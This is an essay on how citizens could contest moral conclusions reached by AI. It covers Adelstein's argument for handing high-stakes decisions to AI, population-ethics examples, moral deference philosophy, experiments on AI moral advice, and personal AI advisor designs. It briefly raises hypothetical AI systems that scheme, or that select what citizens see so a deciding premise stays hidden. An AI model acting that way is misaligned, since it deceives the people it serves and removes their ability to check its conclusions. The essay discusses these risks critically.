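# Personal AI advisors and AI debate as ways for citizens to contest moral conclusions reached by AI

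## AI-produced moral conclusions and why citizens could not check them alone

Personal AI advisors and AI debate are two proposed tools for ordinary people to challenge moral conclusions that AI systems reach. An AI-produced moral conclusion is a claim about what is right or valuable that AI systems reached through reasoning people did not follow step by step. It might be about how much weight a government should give to the suffering of wild animals, or about a larger question, such as whether AI should one day succeed humanity. The proposal that AI systems should answer questions that large grew out of an older plan in which humans would work out the answers themselves.

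### The long reflection and its acceleration

The philosopher Toby Ord set out the older plan in *The Precipice* (2020). He argued that humanity should first reach what he calls existential security, where the risk of extinction or permanent collapse is low and stays low. It should then enter a Long Reflection to work out what the best kind of future would be before taking irreversible steps. In 2018 William MacAskill, the other philosopher behind the idea, imagined perhaps ten billion people debating for 10,000 years. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Long reflection* lists other proposed lengths, from centuries to millions of years.

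In a discussion under Wei Dai's essay *The Long (Self-)Correction*, Ord explained that he wanted to delay only radical choices during the reflection, such as settling the galaxy or building superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability), rather than stop all technology. He pictured the reflection as coming before superintelligence and ideally lasting thousands of years. He was optimistic because philosophy, politics, religion and civil society had together brought large moral improvements over three thousand years without any formal structure, and he saw no reason to cut the process off now.

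The proposed length of the long reflection has since shrunk a great deal. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, argued that AI able to accelerate research could drive a century of technological progress in a few years. The blogger Matthew Adelstein applies the same idea to ethics in his undated essay *For A Deep Reflection*, suggesting that AI-assisted reflection might achieve more in a few years than people could in a thousand. Accelerated reflection means using AI to do in months or years the moral inquiry that a long reflection would have left to people over centuries. Torges (2026), in *How long is the long reflection?*, has the impression that thinkers in the field now take even weeks or months seriously as a possible length.

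The accelerated version changes the order of events as well as the timing. In Ord's version, people reflect before deciding about superintelligence, but the accelerated version requires superintelligence to exist already because it does most of the reflecting.

Torges thinks the short estimates conflate two activities, which he calls learning and becoming. Learning means reaching more accurate beliefs where there is a fact of the matter. AI can speed this up enormously, and he expects people to defer to systems that keep turning out to be right. Becoming means changing what one values and how one decides. Suppose an AI system simulates a person's wiser future self many times and reports that, with more thought, she would want to replace everything she holds dear with supercomputers running quadrillions of very happy beings. She does not want that now, and being told she would eventually want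 it does not change her values. There is also no single privileged way to simulate a wiser self, so different simulations may give different answers, and she would still have to choose among them. On this account, a timeline of months is possible only for people who hand almost all of the reflecting to AI.

A firm moral realist, who holds that moral facts exist regardless of what anyone thinks, could answer that the report is just more learning. Torges grants that AI could speed up the discovery of moral facts, if there are any. He adds that people who learn such a fact must still care enough to act on it, and that on most accounts of motivation, the information alone does not make them care.

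In ratification, living people accept, reject or send back an AI-produced moral conclusion before anyone acts on it. This would let the people who must live with a decision make it with the values they actually hold. It would also give someone outside the AI system a chance to stop an error before it was too late. People must be able to tell, by something better than a guess, whether a conclusion deserves acceptance, though ratification does not require them to repeat a thousand years of argument.

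### Adelstein's case for handing over the decisions

Some people think ratification would be a mistake. Adelstein, writing as Bentham's Bulldog (2026), made this case in a personal guest post in June 2026 for Forethought, a research organisation that studies how to handle very rapid AI progress. *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* argues that AI systems should eventually make most high-stakes decisions. He calls systems "morally reflective" if they revise their priorities in response to moral argument instead of holding this century's moral beliefs fixed.

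He gives three reasons for a handoff. The first is virtue. Evolution shaped humans without regard to morality, but developers can aim directly at compassion and honesty, so he doesn't expect a low limit on how good an AI could be. The second is intelligence, since a world with superintelligence will pose hard factual problems, such as how to divide the resources of space without a race that wastes them. The third is speed, because some threats may require decisions faster than any human can make them.

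He wants the AI systems to philosophise and not merely administer because he thinks a future can lose almost all of its possible value by getting one difficult moral question wrong. He estimates that a world run on a compromise among reasonable moral theories would have under a tenth of the value of the best world, and that a world with no moral plan would have under a tenth of that. He presents these figures as guesses and leaves much of their defence to later essays, but his argument depends heavily on them. If a world with no moral plan is worth less than one percent of the best one, nearly any harm from handing over power looks small by comparison.

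Adelstein does not want the handoff now. He lists six preconditions:

- Alignment: strong evidence that the systems have no hidden motive to scheme, either from consistently good behaviour when they had the chance to misbehave or from research that reads their motives directly.
- Philosophical aptitude: a real interest in moral truth, which surveys of professional philosophers and purpose-built benchmarks could help to establish.
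- No lock-in: a willingness to keep revising their values.
- Coherence: stable preferences that change only for good reasons, which he says current systems lack.
- Intelligence: enough of it for the decisions in question, and "immense cognitive superiority" before they take over most of them.
- Testing: a record of good low-stakes decisions, such as running a company, and then a period in which people make the high-stakes ones in consultation with AI.

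These conditions are demanding, which should somewhat reassure a reader worried about reckless delegation. But they all concern the reasoner, and none requires the public to understand or accept any particular conclusion.

Adelstein offers several replies to the charge that a handoff would disenfranchise humanity. He expects almost all future sentient beings to be digital, so keeping power in human hands would exclude far more beings than a handoff would. One of his preferred routes to a handoff is to give digital minds ordinary political rights, so that they gain power through their numbers. He also suggests a bargain in which humans keep control of the solar system while AI controls the rest of the cosmos. Finally, he finds it plausible that democratic participation matters only for the decisions it produces, since societies already elect representatives, bar children from voting, and do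 not ask people who know nothing about cancer to choose which treatments to develop.

The replies vary in strength. If digital minds with interests are going to exist anyway, the worry about ignoring them is serious and does not depend on any special moral theory. The comparison with elected representatives is weaker, because voters can remove a representative. Adelstein partly answers this objection by proposing that an early handoff include a legal process for humans to take power back. His appeal to the stakes is the most open to challenge. He argues that "galaxies full of value" could outweigh the loss of human control, but in measuring value this way he already assumes that creating very many happy minds is a very great good, which a citizen might want to dispute.

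He does not expect citizens to dispute AI's moral conclusions well. If AI systems announced moral answers that contradicted what people already believed, he thinks people might simply not believe them, much as they give little weight to expert testimony on non-empirical questions. Even those who did believe might not care, like people who conclude that eating meat is wrong and go on eating it. He also argues that societies make the moral corrections they mind least, so the errors left for AI to correct will tend to be the ones people are most attached to. A public with a veto would then block the most valuable advice. He offers no survey evidence for these expectations, though they are plausible.

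Adelstein compares the veto to letting a rank amateur overrule Magnus Carlsen's chess moves. The comparison is persuasive because chess games end and everyone agrees on the result, so Carlsen's record justifies trusting moves that the amateur cannot understand. Moral inquiry has no agreed results that could justify trust in the same way. Adelstein's selection effect survives this objection, and it means that ratification by a public that doesn't understand the reasoning could do real damage. But accepting conclusions without understanding them would also be dangerous if the AI system were wrong, and a citizen who cannot follow the reasoning has only those two options.

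### Two worlds and one premise

A lot can depend on a step that is easy to miss. Suppose a government asks an AI system which of two futures to steer towards. World A contains 10 billion humans, each with a welfare of 80. World B contains 10 trillion digital minds, each with a welfare of 2, and no humans. Welfare measures how well a life goes for the being who lives it, and a life at zero is neither good nor bad for that being. The AI system conducts an inquiry that no person follows, then recommends World B in a report.

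The report relies on totalism, the view that the value of a population is simply its total welfare. A rival family of theories, critical-level views, holds that an extra life makes the world better only if its welfare exceeds some threshold above zero. Each life then counts for its welfare minus the threshold, and a life below the threshold counts against the world. For a population of *n* beings who all have welfare *w*, with a critical level *c*, the value is

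*V* = *n* × (*w* − *c*)

Totalism is the same formula with *c* set to zero. Here is what happens when *c* is 5 instead:

| View | World A | World B | Better world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Totalism (*c* = 0) | 10 billion × 80 = 800 billion | 10 trillion × 2 = 20 trillion | B |
| Critical level of 5 | 10 billion × 75 = 750 billion | 10 trillion × (−3) = −30 trillion | A |

World B is 25 times as good as World A on the first view but a catastrophe on the second. The two worlds are equally good at a critical level of about 1.92, and World A is better at any higher level.

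Adelstein counts both totalism and the critical-level view among the most plausible theories of population ethics, and notes that the best world according to totalism might be actively bad according to the critical-level view. Both have unwelcome implications. Totalism can favour a huge number of barely happy lives over a smaller number of excellent ones, which philosophers call the repugnant conclusion. A critical level of 5 implies that adding someone whose life is mildly good for her makes the world worse.

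A conscientious citizen could check much of the report and still miss the choice that decides its recommendation, which is setting *c* = 0. If she suspected that the AI system had exaggerated how happy the digital minds would be, she could cut their welfare from 2 to 0.2. On totalism, World B would still win by 2 trillion to 800 billion, and the ranking would change only if the digital minds' welfare fell below 0.08. The recommendation would therefore look very robust. The value of *c* might not even appear in the report, because a totalist just adds up the welfare.

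Hedging between the theories would still rest on contestable premises. If the AI system gave each theory a probability and averaged their scores at face value, World B would score higher whenever totalism got more than about 62 percent. The conclusion would then depend on the probability given to totalism and on the assumption that the two theories' scores share a common unit. Adelstein proposes a related approach for the case in which there are no moral facts. Theories would hold seats in a parliament in proportion to the views that people would hold after ideal reflection, and a person or an AI system would have to estimate those proportions.

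The numbers are made up, but the dispute behind them is real. In *Suicidal Compassion* (2026), Dan Hendrycks accuses utilitarians at AI companies of imagining a cosmos filled with blissful AIs and says they might risk human extinction to achieve it. This is a critic's description of his opponents, not evidence of what an AI system would conclude.

### Why a citizen could not check the report alone

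One obstacle is length, because AI systems can produce arguments in parallel, far faster than people can read them. If the reasoning behind the recommendation ran to 100 million words, a person reading 250 words a minute for eight hours a day would need 833 days to read it once. Longer arguments are also more likely to contain a mistake. A reader commenting on *For A Deep Reflection* objected that each step of an argument may be mistaken, so the danger grows with every step taken before anyone checks the result against the world. For example, if an argument has 500 steps that must all hold, and each is independently 99.9 percent likely to be sound, the chance that the whole argument is sound is only about 61 percent.

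A summary would make the report on the two worlds shorter but no less difficult. Most readers of a one-page version would still not notice that adding up welfare is one option among several. To notice this, a citizen would have to know that critical-level views exist or invent one on the spot. Even specialists in population ethics have not settled which option is right. In *The Long (Self-)Correction*, Dai says that people are bad at philosophy, do not realise how bad they are, and are easy to manipulate with plausible-sounding philosophical arguments. Ord's reply was sympathetic, though he was not sure how to turn "humans are bad at philosophy" into a meaningful claim. If Dai is even partly right, a citizen's feeling that she has followed the argument is weak evidence that she has.

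More time or education would not remove the remaining obstacle, which is that there is no agreed test of moral truth. Someone who cannot follow a long mathematical proof may be able to have a computer verify it in a formal language, and someone who knows no pharmacology can look at the results of a drug trial. No comparable check would show whether the critical level is 0 or 5. AI research has a milder version of this problem. Owen Cotton-Barratt, in an article for Forethought (2026), observed that theoretical work on alignment is harder to automate than experimental work because it lacks a verifiable signal of progress. His observation applies at least as well to ethics, though he was not writing about it.

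Adelstein acknowledges that ethics is hard to verify. He proposes first establishing that an AI system is good at philosophy, then asking it whether there are moral truths and, if so, what they are. Whether AI can do philosophy reliably is an open question. Even if it can, a benchmark can't test its answers to the disputed questions, because they have no answer key. A panel of philosophers can judge whether an argument is ingenious and well made, but two excellent philosophers can agree on that and still disagree about World B.

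The long reflection did include a rough substitute for a test. *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, a critical essay, quotes MacAskill's hope that very well-informed people with a vast amount of time would converge on the correct moral view, if there is one. Agreement that lasted for millennia among billions of people with different lives and traditions would be some evidence of truth, though not proof. Accelerated reflection would not provide that evidence. Adelstein suggests that governments could instead require leading models from several companies to agree on a plan before power passes to the models. He means this mainly as a guard against any one company's narrow interests. If the models learned their ethics from similar material, their agreement would be much weaker evidence of moral truth than lasting agreement among people.

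Help from other AI systems might reduce the first two obstacles. It is less clear that anything could reduce the third, although a citizen who knew that the verdict depended on the critical level could at least form a view about it. A personal AI advisor is an AI system that helps one person examine a conclusion. In the invented case, a citizen could ask her advisor which assumptions would reverse the recommendation if they were false, then question it about the critical level for as long as she liked. Debate is a protocol in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a less able judge decides between them. The system arguing for World A would have a strong incentive to point out the zero critical level, and the judge could focus on that point without reading the other 100 million words.

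## What it takes to contest a moral conclusion

A citizen could question an advisor or watch a debate without contesting the AI's conclusion. Suppose the government publishes the AI system's recommendation of World B, the future with 10 trillion digital minds and no humans, and then holds a referendum. The citizen votes no because a world without people appals her. Her vote counts, and her reaction may be sound, but nobody has to find out whether the recommendation contains a mistake. If she asks for an explanation instead, she might learn that World B has far more total welfare than World A, which is accurate but gives her no way to challenge the recommendation. Or an eloquent advisor might change her mind for a reason that may or may not be good.

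Contesting a conclusion means giving a reason against it to someone who has to address that reason. Whether people need to be able to do this depends partly on what could be wrong with taking a moral belief on someone else's word, which is an older question in moral philosophy.

### The case against moral deference

Howell (2012), in *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference*, imagines a phone app that answers moral questions as reliably as a map app gives directions. He tries to explain why many people who happily follow the map app would feel uneasy about the moral app, even if they assumed its answers were correct. By deference he means forming and keeping a belief because someone else believes it. A person who takes advice, sees the reason behind it and holds the belief for that reason is not deferring.

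Howell finds some kinds of deference more troubling than others. A citizen who accepts the AI system's estimate of how many digital minds a star could support defers about a fact, and Howell sees little wrong with that. If she is already a totalist and lets the system calculate the total, she defers about how her own values apply, which is somewhat worse. If she lets it set the critical level at zero, she takes on a value she never held. Howell calls this foundational deference and finds it the most troubling kind, and it determines the answer in the case of the two worlds.

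Hills (2013), in *Moral Testimony*, thinks that a person who defers on a moral question lacks understanding. Someone who is only told that eating animals is wrong might come to know it without grasping why. On Hills's account, a person who understands why a moral claim is true can do six things. She can follow an explanation of the claim, explain it in her own words, draw the conclusion from the reasons, and supply the reasons when given the conclusion. In a similar case that differs in some detail, she can also draw the conclusion from the reasons and supply the reasons for the conclusion. People acquire these abilities through practice, much as they learn to swim, so one person can't simply give them to another.

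Hills also connects understanding with acting well. If a shopkeeper gives the right change only because a friend told him to, he does the right thing, but not for the reasons that make it right.

Howell doubts that a lack of understanding fully explains what is wrong with moral deference, and he illustrates this with invented characters. Urkel has mastered moral theory but has no moral intuitions, so he looks up his basic judgements on the app and reasons flawlessly from them. Alastair reasons from his own strong intuitions but has made a subtle error. On Hills's account, Urkel understands and Alastair doesn't, because nobody can understand why a false claim is true. Yet Alastair seems to have a virtue that Urkel lacks. Ursula can't explain her moral views at all, but she reliably does the right thing and feels the right way about it. Howell concludes that the trouble with a deferred belief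 is its isolation from the rest of a person's character. Someone who defers may learn that suffering is wrong and not care, or fail to notice that the new belief conflicts with others they hold.

Hills reasonably replies that a belief someone "just sees" to be true can be equally isolated, and that trusting a good source might be a first step towards a more coherent view.

The philosopher Iskra Fileva gives a more civic reason, which *Rage against the authority machines* (Landes, Voinea and Uszkai, 2024) adopts in discussing AI moral advisors. Members of a community govern its moral life together, so they owe each other the use of their own judgement. Those who always defer are free-riding, and they remove a check on authorities who are wrong. For public decisions this seems a better reason than Howell's, because a government badly needs to know when its advisers are mistaken and has little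 business judging its citizens' characters.

### The case for following a reliable adviser

A person who insists on her own judgement when an adviser is more likely to be right is taking a risk with other people's interests. Enoch (2014) makes roughly this argument for deference in *A Defense Of Moral Deference*, saying that people have a duty to minimise their risk of doing wrong. Hills recounts an example from the philosopher Karen Jones. Peter opposes sexism but is bad at recognising the subtler cases. When women told him that certain men were sexist and he couldn't see why, Jones thinks he should have taken their word for it. If he had waited until he understood, other people would have suffered the consequences.

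*Testimony and Moral Understanding* (2013), a short philosophy blog post, makes a related point against Hills. It grants that testimony gives knowledge at best, and that understanding is better. But it argues that relying on testimony can be less than ideal without being bad, and that a person doesn't gain understanding by ignoring a reliable source. Howell and Hills concede much of this. Howell thinks that deferring is often the right act, even though it reveals or causes a shortcoming in the person. Hills accepts that some people would do better to find someone who can tell them what to do. The stakes in World B strengthen the argument. If the recommendation is correct, the lives of 10 trillion beings depend on it, and a citizen's moral growth seems minor by comparison.

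The best reply to this comes from Paulina Sliwa, another defender of deference, whose argument Hills summarises. Sliwa thinks that incidental features of the usual examples explain the unease. Some examples involve people who don't know basic moral truths, which is disturbing in itself, and some involve people who seem to be dodging responsibility. Others involve controversial questions, such as whether eating meat is wrong, on which nobody can reasonably expect to find a reliable source. She argues that trusting moral testimony is fine when these features are absent. But her defence doesn't cover deferring to an AI system on whether a vast number of barely good lives could make up for the end of humanity, because that question is also highly controversial.

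A defender could reply that a sufficiently good AI system would be the reliable source that earlier disputes lacked. Howell describes how someone could test this by checking an adviser's record on questions they can judge, then trusting it on questions they can't. This works when the two sets of questions are alike, but a long record of good advice about promises and kindness would be weak evidence that an adviser is right about the critical level.

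The case for deferring to AI on moral questions depends on the AI being reliable, and people would need a way to establish that it is. In ethics, one of the few ways is to see whether its conclusions survive objections. So even someone who cares only about outcomes, not citizens' virtue, has a reason to want those conclusions open to contest.

### Whether correct answers would be enough

*Bearing the Moral Weight* (Susienka, 2026) argues that handing AI the decisions that judges make about defendants, doctors make about patients and citizens make for one another degrades people, even when the AI reliably gives the same answers as human experts. In Susienka's view, a defendant facing life in prison deserves a decision from someone who appreciates what it means for that particular life and takes responsibility for it. She thinks an AI system could recommend the same sentence but could do neither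 of these things, so the defendant would be denied what philosophers call recognition respect, the respect that people deserve simply as moral agents.

Following the philosopher John Dewey, Susienka argues that citizens who stop taking part in important decisions lose their sense of "effective responsibility" for their society, and with it some of the capacities they exercise by taking responsibility. She wants people to have a right to a human decision in at least some high-stakes cases, and would let public deliberation settle which ones.

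She doesn't claim that dignity outweighs everything. AI might sometimes be the best option overall, and someone from a group that human judges have long treated unfairly might prefer an AI judge. Her argument about the defendant depends on AI being unable to recognise anyone as an equal. Adelstein, who hopes for compassionate AI, would probably dispute that. Her argument about citizens is stronger because people could lose the habit of responsibility however wise the AI was. She doesn't measure this loss, though, so its size is unknown.

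Her argument also supports having humans decide, but it does not settle how good their decision must be. If the public approved World B without realising that the recommendation assumed a critical level of zero, it would have taken responsibility for a choice it did not know it was making.

### Five tests

The five tests below draw on these philosophers' arguments, but none of the philosophers offers a checklist for contesting a conclusion that AI produced. The selection and wording are new, and someone else could reasonably write different tests. Each test can be met to a greater or lesser degree.

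- Understanding: the citizen can state the premise that carries the conclusion.
- Reach: she can challenge any step, value premises included.
- Answer: someone owes her a reply.
- Effect: a good objection can change the outcome.
- Independence: she does not rely for any of this on the system that produced the conclusion.

In the example of the two worlds, a citizen passes the understanding test if she can say something like "World B wins only because every life above zero counts in full, even a barely good one." Repeating that World B has the higher total would not be enough. Based on Hills's abilities, one way to check is to ask her what would happen if the digital minds had a welfare of 6 instead of 2. With a critical level of 5, each of them would then add 1 to the value of World B, for a total of 10 trillion against World A's 750 billion. World B would win on both theories, and a citizen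 who can work out roughly why understands what the dispute is about.

This is a weaker requirement than moral understanding in Hills's sense because she need not know whether totalism is true. Alastair would pass, but Ursula might not, which is a drawback because her judgement about World B could be better than that of people who argue well. *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong*, a paper in the journal *Ethics*, similarly criticises Hills's account for leaving out the importance of first-hand experience. The test should at least let Ursula point to a case instead of naming a principle. For example, she might describe a life with a welfare of 2 and say that adding more such lives does not make up for losing everyone alive now.

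The reach of a challenge matters because of foundational deference. A government could invite comments on every welfare estimate but treat the zero critical level as a technical setting, leaving citizens unable to dispute the assumption that decides the matter. Citizens should also be able to question the choice of options. They might ask, for example, why the AI system compared only two worlds when a third could keep 10 billion humans and add digital minds elsewhere.

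If a citizen objects that a life barely worth living should not count in full, the government could reply that a positive critical level also has unwelcome implications. This would engage with her objection and might even persuade her, whereas repeating that the AI system has considered the matter carefully would not. Howell observes that people feel let down by someone who defends a moral claim only by citing an authority. The reply should come from whoever intends to act on the recommendation, although AI could help to write it.

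It is harder to judge whether objections have the effect they should, because there is no agreed test of a good moral objection. A modest test is still possible. If a citizen shows that a small positive critical level would reverse the ranking, and the inquiry has no argument for a lower one, the government should send the recommendation back. The formal power to send it back would not be enough. Susienka doubts that officials with the power to override an AI system would often use it, given the pressure to conform and the savings that depend on leaving the system alone. She cites the legal scholar Karen Yeung's warning about "moral crumple zones", people whose main function is to take the blame when a system fails. If a citizens' panel had never rejected a recommendation, an outsider could not easily tell whether it was in this position or had simply received good recommendations.

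People can learn from sources they don't trust, so the need for independence has to be stated carefully. Landes, Voinea and Uszkai give the example of a man who wants a friend to know that it is raining. He can tell her, so that she relies on his word, or point at the window, so that she sees for herself. A citizen can likewise weigh an argument from the AI system that recommended World B without trusting the system. But the system, like the man, can also choose what to show. If it wrote the report, selected the passages the citizen reads and summarised the objections, every argument she sees might be sound and the critical level might still never come up.

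A referendum alone would let citizens change the outcome without the AI system's help, but it would not help with understanding, reach or answer. A good explanation would help with understanding, but perhaps with nothing else.

### What moves people who take moral advice from AI

In *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, Landes, Francis and Everett (2026) report three online experiments in the UK that tested whether people who changed their minds after hearing from an AI system did so because they had weighed its reasons. If they did, persuasion would be decent evidence of understanding.

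In their first study, 189 participants each read six everyday dilemmas. In one, someone has agreed to sell an old laptop to an uncle for $200 and then finds that it would sell for $300 online. Participants read four sentences of advice that favoured either the selfish or the altruistic option, then used a slider from −50 (selfish) to 50 (altruistic) to mark what should be done. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, wrote all the advice, but the researchers told some participants that it came from "Frederick Shields", who supposedly had a PhD in philosophy.

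Participants who read selfish advice gave answers about 13 points more selfish than those who read altruistic advice (p = .001). The advisor's identity had no significant effect on their answers (p = .29) or on how much the advice influenced them (p = .70). They did rate the human advisor as more reliable (57.6 against 51.1 on a 100-point scale) and more trustworthy. Both effects were small. Partial eta squared, the share of variation a factor accounts for after allowing for the others, was .03 for reliability and .04 for trustworthiness. The difference in trustworthiness appeared only when the advice was altruistic.

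"Equally persuaded" slightly overstates what this study found. The published statistics imply a 95 percent interval for the difference between the human's influence and the AI's that runs from about 13 points in one direction to about 9 in the other, so the study could have missed a fairly large difference. It also had no comparison group without advice, so it can't show how far either kind of advice moved people from where they started.

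The second study was better on both counts. The researchers registered their hypotheses in advance, and 490 participants answered a dilemma before and after an exchange with AdviceAI, which was GPT-4o instructed to be either very useful or useless. For example, when a participant asked about lazy teammates, the useless version suggested daily interpretive dance and at least three varieties of potted plant. After two exchanges, participants rated the useless version at −33.4 and the useful one at 38.0 on a scale from −50 to 50, a very large standardised difference (Cohen's *d* = 3.44). Everyone then read competent advice from the first study, presented as though AdviceAI had just written it.

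Answers moved by an average of 18.5 points. Selfish and altruistic advice from the useful version pushed answers about 24 points apart, and a bad record did not significantly weaken the effect (p = .298). If anything, the useless version was slightly more persuasive, and the 95 percent interval includes a reduction in the effect of at most about 5 points. This evidence is much firmer than the first study's evidence about human and AI advisors. Participants nonetheless said they were less willing to follow the useless version (partial eta squared of .23). The main limitation is that the study used only two dilemmas, chosen because advice on them had worked in the first study, so the size of the shift may not be typical.

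In the third study, also preregistered, 663 participants used the useful version of AdviceAI and then read selfish advice in one of three forms. One group read good reasons. Another read only a recommendation, which the researchers padded to the same length with a neutral restatement of the dilemma. The last group read absurd reasons, such as that laptops become sentient and might feel underappreciated at $200.

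The form of the advice clearly mattered overall (partial eta squared of .10), but only because of the absurd reasons. Taken together, the groups given good reasons or no reasons moved from 25.3 to 16.9 on the slider, and Landes and colleagues found no significant difference between them. By the published averages, the shift was about 10 points with good reasons and 7 without, so a small advantage for good reasons remains possible. Absurd reasons moved people about 7 points the other way, towards altruism. This differed substantially from the effect of the bare recommendation (partial eta squared of .09), but the researchers had not predicted that absurd reasons would backfire and advise caution about the result.

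They conclude that people decide case by case whether to defer to AI advice, and do so if it seems good enough. They also report that Krügel and colleagues independently found much the same in 2026. In that study, which used a dilemma about sacrificing someone to save others, adding a justification did not make ChatGPT's advice more persuasive.

The third study's result may have an explanation other than deference. Anyone who reads that the laptop could sell for $300 instead of $200 already knows the reason to sell it online. A bare recommendation might prompt people to give that reason more weight, and spelling it out would then add little. The experiment can't distinguish between this explanation and deference. This explanation would apply less well to World B, because few people could make the case for totalism themselves.

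On either reading, a citizen's agreement is poor evidence that she passes the understanding test, and her own account of how she reached it isn't much better. Participants who read good reasons were more likely than those who read none to say that the advice had made them rethink, but the study found no evidence that their views changed more. To test understanding, a government would have to ask people to state the deciding premise and apply it to a changed case. People do reject absurd advice, but this is little reassurance because a zero critical level doesn't look absurd.

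These experiments can't show how people would respond to a recommendation about succession. The dilemmas set self-interest against consideration for others in familiar matters such as promises and family, whereas the choice between the two worlds depends on what makes a future good. Nobody has intuitions from experience about 10 trillion digital minds. That might make people defer more, as Landes and colleagues suspect could happen with complex medical dilemmas. But people might also defer less, because the end of humanity is much more alarming than anything at stake in the experiments. The shifts were modest, and in the third study the average answer stayed on the altruistic side after selfish advice. The researchers didn't test whether the changes lasted.

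Participants also had no chance to argue. The researchers had prepared the crucial advice beforehand, and participants could not ask AdviceAI about the assumptions behind it or get an opposing view from another system.

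## Giving each person an AI advisor

Unlike the participants in those experiments, a citizen with a personal AI advisor could question the advice she received. How much this helps her depends on the advisor's design. Philosophers have proposed several kinds of "artificial moral advisors", which differ in whose values they reason from, whether they test the user or argue for her, what information they may take in, and when they speak up.

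### Whose values the advisor reasons from

In 2018 Alberto Giubilini and Julian Savulescu proposed an AI advisor that works from moral principles its user has chosen. It collects facts the user would struggle to find and explains what those principles imply. In *Ethical Issues with Artificial Ethics Assistants*, O'Neill, Klincewicz and Kemmer (2022) give the example of Flora, a diner who could use this kind of help. She cares about animals and the environment but doesn't know whether fish feel pain or which dish took the most resources to produce.

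World B is harder because the missing piece is a value. Suppose the citizen tells her advisor that everyone's welfare matters equally. Both a totalist and someone who holds a critical-level view can accept that principle, since both count two lives with the same welfare equally. The advisor would have to choose between the two views. If it simply added up the welfare, it would set the critical level at zero on her behalf, as the report did.

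Giubilini later criticised advisors that depend on stated principles, arguing that people's values change and that people often don't know what they value until they have to choose. *Know Thyself, Improve Thyself* (Giubilini, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) proposes inferring values from the user's own writing instead. Its hypothetical system, iSAGE, is a language model further trained on texts the user selects, such as reflections on ethical topics, social media posts and conversations about moral dilemmas. It would tell her how the kind of person who made her past choices ranks certain values, and how that person would therefore probably decide. It would also state its confidence and the factors behind its answer, so that she could reject its description of her.

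The proposal is purely theoretical. Giubilini and colleagues cite research in which language models judged users' preferences with over 80 percent accuracy when the models were confident, but they acknowledge that nobody has tested this for moral guidance. Better accuracy might not help much with World B, because hardly anyone has written about critical levels. An advisor could try to infer the citizen's level from her remarks about having children or about factory farming. Even if the system told her that the value was already hers, she would then be taking a basic value from an AI system, which is the deference that Howell found most troubling.

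Another choice is whether the advisor follows the values she has now or those she would have after more thought. Kuilman, Nyholm and colleagues (2025), in *Is Meaningful Human Control Over Personalised AI Assistants Possible?*, describe this trade-off for AI assistants in general. An assistant that follows idealised preferences may be harder for its user to understand, while one that follows her exact preferences may miss changes in them or keep her in a bad routine. A citizen who can't understand why her advisor objects to World B is no better off than she was with the original report.

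In 2020, Lara and Deckers proposed a Socratic assistant that questions the user about her beliefs instead of supplying values. It assesses whether her replies fit the facts, use clear concepts and follow logically. Giubilini and colleagues doubt that even this is neutral, because prizing logical argument may favour the theory that moral claims are true or false and may leave too little room for emotion. Howell's Ursula, who reliably does the right thing but can't explain why, would probably do badly in such a dialogue even if her horror at World B were justified.

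Questions still seem the best starting point for contesting a conclusion, because they let the citizen decide the critical level. But the advisor must know a good deal of population ethics to ask the right ones, and its choice of questions influences her. Guidance on this is limited. O'Neill and colleagues distinguish between living up to one's values, applying them to a case, and questioning the values themselves. They concentrate on application and leave the rest for future work, but a citizen facing World B mostly needs help questioning her values.

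### Testing the user or arguing for her

An advisor can look for weaknesses in its user's view or help her get that view accepted. O'Neill and colleagues credit Seville and Field with suggesting in 2000 that AI could play devil's advocate in moral reasoning. Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025), in *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, want AI agents to be firmly on the user's side. They are writing about agents that will search, shop and correspond for people, and they worry that the companies that dominate those activities online will control the agents too.

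Such a "platform agent" would be a go-between that serves the company. It would know its user as well as a close friend does, and could steer her by approving or disapproving of her tastes and decisions. An agent advocate would represent only the user, as a lawyer represents a client, and could run on her own hardware or in an encrypted private cloud. Kapoor and colleagues think agent advocates would require broad public access to computing power and to AI models that platforms don't own, along with open technical standards and regulation that stops platforms from shutting out competitors.

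Their concern also applies to moral advice. If the company behind the recommendation of World B also supplied the citizen's advisor, it would have a motive to keep her attention away from the critical level. An advocate would remove that conflict of interest, but if it only makes the best case for whatever she already thinks, it may never tell her that a weak objection fails.

A good lawyer tells a client in private that her case has a hole in it and then makes the best of the case in court. A personal advisor could also do both jobs, provided that it tested first and drafted afterwards. Someone who has already read a polished version of her first thought may be reluctant to give it up. (An advocate with the power to vote for her would raise further problems, which belong to the design of public decisions.)

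An advisor that tests its user's objections could talk her out of a sound one if it argues much better than she does.

### What the advisor may take in

Matthieu Queloz raised a version of this danger in a commentary on Benjamin Lang's design for personalised AI advisors. Lang (2026) quotes and answers the objection in *Assessing the Risk of Domination and Depoliticized Aspiration with Personalized AI Advisors*. Queloz imagines a dispute about what the user really values, in which the advisor points out that she felt differently on 132 earlier occasions. The advisor may still be wrong, but its perfect recall gives it an authority that she will find hard to resist. Lang replies that a large amount of reliable evidence should be hard to resist, and that she ought to take it just as seriously if it came from 30 of her closest friends and relatives or from her own journals.

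Lang seems right that the record is good evidence of what she used to value, but it is much weaker evidence of what she should think now. A citizen who has just come across the idea of a critical level may well say things that don't fit her history, and an advisor that treated them as outliers would mistake what she had learned for an error. Thirty friends might disagree about what the pattern meant, whereas a single advisor would give her one interpretation.

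Queloz's larger fear is that powerful outsiders will use advisors to manipulate people. Lang's answer is that once the advisor has a user, it should have a "single intake valve" that admits only what she tells it or gives it. She would still read the news and talk to friends, so outside ideas could reach it through her, but no company or government could give it information directly. iSAGE is far more open, as Giubilini and colleagues imagine connecting it to email, financial data, fitness trackers and even models of other people, so that a user could "Ask Peter Singer".

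Lang concedes that the builder could still influence users through the commitments built into the advisor. An advisor needs some logic to identify contradictions, some standards of evidence, and some theory of how a person's values change over time. He thinks many of these are so basic that no intelligible conversation could do without them, though he suggests disclosing some to users. The theory of value change deserves more suspicion than the logic, because the advisor would use it to judge whether a citizen's new reaction to World B is growth or a lapse. Lang also admits that outsiders would have trouble verifying that a company had followed his design.

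If an advisor is built on a language model, a valve that restricts its inputs comes rather late, because the model has already learned from an enormous amount of text and its developer has already trained it to prefer some kinds of answer. If it learned from much the same material as the system that recommended World B, both might share the unexamined assumption that welfare should be added up, and restricting later inputs would not reveal this.

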